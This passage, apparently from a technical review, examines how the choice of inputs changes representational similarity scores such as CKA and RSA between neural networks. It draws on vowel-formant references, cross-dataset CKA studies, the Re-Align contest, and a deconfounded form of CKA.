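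An example from Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth shows how the choice of inputs can hide a difference between two codes. In the first code, four units respond to directions around a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each unit is silent for the half of the circle facing away from its own. The second code rotates all four preferred directions by 45 degrees, which changes the activations but still lets a linear readout recover every direction perfectly. If researchers test only two opposite directions, the inner products between responses are the same in both codes. With four directions 90 degrees apart, the inner product between responses to neighbouring directions is 0 in one code and 0.5 in the other, and linear CKA between the codes is 0.82.

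### Vowels as an external reference

Researchers rarely know how a network should arrange its inputs, so when a different set of inputs changes the result, they can't tell which result is wrong. Khaous and Wisniewski found an exception in vowels. The sound of a vowel depends largely on its first two formants, the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which vary with how high and how far back the tongue is. Phoneticians have plotted vowels on these two axes since the 1950s. Standard signal processing recovers the formants from a recording, so one can compute how far apart any two vowels should be without using the models being compared.

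They used recordings of read speech in 15 languages, from Spanish with 5 vowel categories to English with 28. Each row of a matrix stands for a vowel category rather than a single recording. For each category, they averaged a model's activations over all instances of the vowel and took the median formants of the same instances. They used RSA to compare the distances between categories in the model's best layer with the formant distances.

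Khaous and Wisniewski call the formant distances an "external reference" rather than a ground truth because formant measurements contain errors. The distances also describe only one property of the sound, and a good speech model may need to represent others. They are still usable because they are fixed before anyone looks at a model. References computed separately from two halves of the recordings agreed almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.997, but this check would not detect a mistake that the software makes in both halves.

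### A scale with fixed points

The researchers compared the reference with 27 representations, including several controls that show what high and low scores mean. The table gives the median RSA score over the 15 languages.

| Compared with the vowel reference | Score |
|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0.99997 |
| 8 pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.900 |
| 3 spectral descriptions of the sound, without learning | 0.854 |
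| 4 neural audio codecs (networks that compress sound) | 0.842 |
| The first four formants as a list of numbers | 0.757 |
| 9 untrained speech networks | 0.502 |
| An image model that received pictures of the sound's spectrum, at two frame rates | 0.330 |

The unit of this *anchored scale* is the distance from the untrained networks to the reference itself. Pre-trained models score 0.047 higher than spectral descriptions, which is 9.4 percent of that distance. The distance depends on the measure, since untrained networks score 0.67 on linear CKA and 0.83 on Procrustes. A score of 0.87 is therefore 74 percent of the way from an untrained network to a perfect match on RSA, 61 percent on CKA and only 25 percent on Procrustes.

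The row for the four formants shows that a low score doesn't always mean the information is missing. The four formants include the two that define the reference, yet they score lower than the spectral descriptions. This is probably because the pipeline compares representations by the angle between them but uses ordinary distance for the reference.

### Which vowels, and how many

Khaous and Wisniewski tested how much the choice of vowels matters by drawing 500 random sets of English vowels at each of several sizes. For each set, they computed the gap between HuBERT, a model pre-trained on speech, and a standard spectral description. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the gaps follow a normal distribution.

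| Vowels in the set | Average gap | Standard deviation across sets | Sets that put the spectral description ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 1% |
| 28 | 0.059 | – | – |

If two researchers each picked five vowels at random, the gaps they reported would differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the effect they want to measure (0.0545). Changing the number of vowels shifts the average gap by only 0.005.

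The number of vowels in a set doesn't affect the average result, but it determines how far the result from a single set can stray from that average. Part of the improvement with larger sets is automatic, because they overlap more. Two random sets of 20 vowels out of 28 have about 14 in common, while two sets of five usually share one or none.

Nobody would choose vowels at random, so the researchers also looked at only the sets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of real languages. This reduced the standard deviation for five vowels from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the effect. They also could not find a short description of a set that would predict its result. Four statistics of how well a set covers the vowel space explained only 10 percent of the variance in the gap.

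Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 categories raised scores by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028. Coarse categories therefore make weak representations look closer to strong ones.

Researchers also decide which recordings to include, and they often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. The cut-off varies between studies. In Polish, the one language where the spectral description came out ahead, raising the cut-off from 0 to 100 milliseconds shrank its lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that the cut-off would matter most in languages where it removed some vowels much more than others. Across the 15 languages, however, the correlation between how unevenly it removed vowels and how much it changed the result was only 0.12, so checking what a filter removes doesn't replace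 running the comparison with and without it.

### Which rankings survive

A gap can change a lot without changing the models' order. The next table gives rank correlations between two orderings of the same representations in English. The last column leaves out the untrained networks and the image model, which are easy to place at the bottom.

| What changes between the two orderings | All 27 | 16 without controls |
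|---|---|---|
| The set of vowels, 20 in each | 0.969 | 0.921 |
| The set of vowels, 14 in each | 0.926 | 0.838 |
| The set of vowels, 5 in each | 0.539 | 0.313 |
| The measure, from RSA to Procrustes | 0.872 | 0.635 |

This table supports the title of Khaous and Wisniewski's paper, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, only for small sets of vowels. With five vowels, switching to other vowels changes the ranking of the models more than switching from RSA to Procrustes does, but with 14 or 20 vowels, switching the measure changes it more. Five vowels have only ten distances between them, so the rank correlation can change only in steps of 0.012, and in one language with five vowels, four models had exactly the same score.

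The title's claim has stronger support when applied to the size of the pre-trained models' advantage. That advantage is 9.4 percent of the anchored scale with RSA, 8.7 percent with linear CKA and 6.7 percent with Procrustes. With 14 English vowels, the middle half of the random sets spans 10.7 percent. The researchers acknowledge that these figures aren't quite comparable, because the 10.7 percent comes from repeated draws in a single language.

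Across all 15 languages, the three measures also order the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. Without the controls, the correlation between CKA and Procrustes drops to 0.78, so much of the agreement comes from the measures separating trained networks from untrained ones. The study doesn't establish which measure recovers the vowel arrangement best. Khaous and Wisniewski expect that the answer would again depend on the vowels.

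Rankings of languages are less stable than rankings of models. When languages are ranked by how well the representations match the reference, the rankings from two ways of computing distances have a correlation of only 0.43. A finding that a model represents Polish better than Thai may therefore reflect a choice made during preparation. Such a comparison also can't hold the vowels constant, because the languages have different ones.

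Choosing the best layer also biases the comparison, because a pre-trained model can have 25 layers to choose from and a spectral description has only one. The same problem arises when taking the best of many layer pairs. Khaous and Wisniewski attribute 46 percent of the typical advantage of pre-trained models to this choice of layer. They found the same bias with dSprites, a set of computer-generated images whose underlying factors are known exactly. At its best layer, a ResNet-50 matched those factors better than raw pixels did (0.731 compared with 0.693). At a fixed relative depth, the ResNet-50 scored 0.605, and raw pixels beat all three trained models in the test.

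### From one image collection to another

Outside speech, researchers can at least check whether a result from one set of inputs holds on another. In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier studies had mostly varied the models and kept the inputs fixed. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger check in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections, giving 2,016 scores per collection. They then correlated the scores between every pair of collections.

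Similarity scores from different collections had an average correlation of 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So two models that are unusually similar on one collection tend to be unusually similar on another, but more than 40 percent of the variance in the scores isn't shared. Scores from collections of aircraft and medical images correlated weakly with scores from almost every other collection. Scores varied most between collections for moderately similar pairs of models, which are usually the pairs whose ranking is in doubt.

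The models' training objective had the largest effect on how well similarities between them carried over from one set of images to another, while architecture had little effect. Similarities carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and worst between models trained on labels and models trained on images with captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, so it represents images differently when they don't fit those categories. However, only models trained on captions used the very largest datasets, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the training objective from that of the training data.

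The inputs also affect tests that judge a measure by the models' behaviour. On single-domain datasets, such as flowers, models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. The same measure could therefore pass a behavioural test on flowers and fail it on ImageNet, even with the same models.

### Choosing images to make models disagree

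Re-Align (2026), a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, ran a contest based on this dependence. About 140 vision models were available. Blue Teams had to choose the 20 models with the highest average CKA on a fixed set of hidden images. Red Teams had to choose 1,000 images, from ObjectNet or the ImageNet validation set, that made the average CKA between models as low as possible.

The winning Red Team chose only images of dogs and their wild relatives. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* explains why. A representation can be written as $X = M + W$, where each row of $M$ is the average representation of that image's class and $W$ holds the deviations from that average. If the images include dogs, cars and furniture, every competent classifier separates the classes, and the networks largely agree on $M$. If all images come from one class,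 every row of $M$ is the same, so centring removes $M$ and leaves only the deviations.

A calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two networks agree completely on the class averages but their deviations are unrelated. If $B$ is the shared table of inner products from the averages, and the tables from the deviations have norm $\|E\|_F$ in both networks, then with many images

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\|B\|_F^2}{\|B\|_F^2 + \|E\|_F^2}.$$

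Suppose two networks have the same average representation for each of ten classes, but their deviations from those averages are unrelated. Suppose also that the averages vary equally in 9 directions, the deviations vary equally in 200, and each part has half of the variance. The squared norms of the two parts' Gram matrices are then in the ratio $\tfrac19$ to $\tfrac1{200}$, so CKA is 0.96 and the networks look nearly identical. On images from a single class, CKA would be close to zero and the same networks would look unrelated.

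The real result was less extreme, with an average CKA of 0.446 across the full set of models. The team started with 6,250 images of 118 dog breeds and 7 wild species, then searched for the 1,000 that minimised CKA among 25 trial models. The breeds are ImageNet classes that many of the models had learned to distinguish, so the choice didn't remove all agreement about categories. The abstract of *Dogs aren't Cars*, the winners' later paper, nevertheless describes the signal as entirely gone. The contest also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing dogs. The score was one minus the average CKA, and the runner-up reached 0.550, close to the winner's 0.554. Comparing CKA on a random set of dog photographs with CKA on a random set of all photographs would be a cleaner test.

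Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* describes how the same entrants won the Blue Team track with a group of mostly small convolutional networks. The group's average CKA was 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the baseline entry. The entrants had expected vision transformers to be most alike, and they suggest that the small networks were more similar because they lack the capacity to develop different solutions. Shared convolutional design could also explain the similarity, since even untrained networks cluster by architecture under CKA. The entrants' choice of group depended on how they calculated similarity in advance. One trial calculation favoured a group of larger ResNets and the other favoured the small networks, which then did better on the hidden images.

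Testing whether two networks share broad categories requires images from many of them, while images from one narrow category suit questions about finer differences. The winners conclude that evaluations should use images from one narrow category, because CKA otherwise measures whether networks are competent at the same task. This is too general, since telling dogs from cars is part of what a network represents.

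### Removing the similarity of the raw inputs

Instead of changing the inputs, one can try to subtract their influence. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, even a random one. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui and colleagues treat this as a confounder. If $K$ is a network's table of inner products between inputs and $K^0$ is the same table for the raw inputs, they replace $K$ by

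$$K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle},$$

which removes the part of $K$ that is proportional to $K^0$. After removing any negative eigenvalues this creates, they compute CKA as usual. For RSA, they do the same with tables of distances.

Their first example compares two ResNets whose weights they had scrambled with separate random noise. In the first layer, CKA between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained ResNet and a copy fine-tuned on new images. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. But the example uses only 20 images, and Gröger and colleagues showed that small samples inflate CKA by chance. If the effective dimension were 5 in both layers, the null baseline would be 0.26, so part of the remaining 0.43 may be due to chance.

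A larger test compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. A pair passed if its similarity score was higher than the scores between random networks. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, none of the 50 pairs passed with ordinary CKA, and all of them passed with corrected CKA. Averaged over all blocks, the correction raised the share of pairs that passed from 24 to 50 percent for CKA and from 2 to 25 percent for RSA. No pair passed in the last four blocks with any version of either measure, but the networks may really differ there because they had learned different classes.

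The correction mattered most when the inputs changed between comparisons. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each copy with the original on text in the copy's language. They expected languages further from English to change the model more. The rank correlation with this expected order was −0.23 for ordinary CKA and 0.72 for corrected CKA. For four styles of image, the correlation rose only from 0.68 to 0.75. When they varied only the seed and compared CKA with accuracy on corrupted images, as Ding and colleagues had done, the correlation barely rose, from 0.139 to 0.145.

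They advise against the correction when input similarity is part of what researchers want to study, and see little need for it when all comparisons use one domain. Input similarity is clearly part of what the vowel test studies, because the test's reference comes from the sound itself. Subtracting acoustic similarity could therefore remove part of the right answer. The correction would also do little about dogs and cars, because networks agree on those categories well beyond what the pixels have in common.

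### What a benchmark should report about its inputs

Khaous and Wisniewski's basic argument applies to every domain, since no measure can correct for omitted rows, but their numbers may not apply outside their own data. The results on which vowels to compare come from English alone, and each row averages over many recordings. A benchmark with 10,000 separate images has far more rows, and swapping a few at random would change little. Ciernik and colleagues found that a varied sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate CKA accurately for a collection the size of ImageNet. But a larger sample doesn't help if all the images are of the wrong kind, as in the dog example. Brain studies are closer to the vowel case, because they often compare a few dozen conditions, or as few as eight categories.

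Without an external reference, a benchmark can't establish which inputs give the right answer, but it can let readers see how much the answer depends on them. For that, it needs to report:

- The full list of inputs and, where rows are averages, every category, because summary statistics predicted so little of the effect in vowels.
- Any rule for excluding inputs, with results with and without it.
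- The ranking of the measures on several sets of inputs, both broad and narrow. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) does something similar for language models by computing CKA separately on general text, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about truthfulness.
- Scores for shuffled inputs and for untrained networks on each set, since both kinds of floor can move with the inputs.
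- The rule for choosing layers, and results at matched depth if some models have more layers than others.

Repeating ReSi's vision tests on photographs from a single class would show whether Jaccard similarity, which ReSi recommends, captures only differences between classes or also finer differences within a class.
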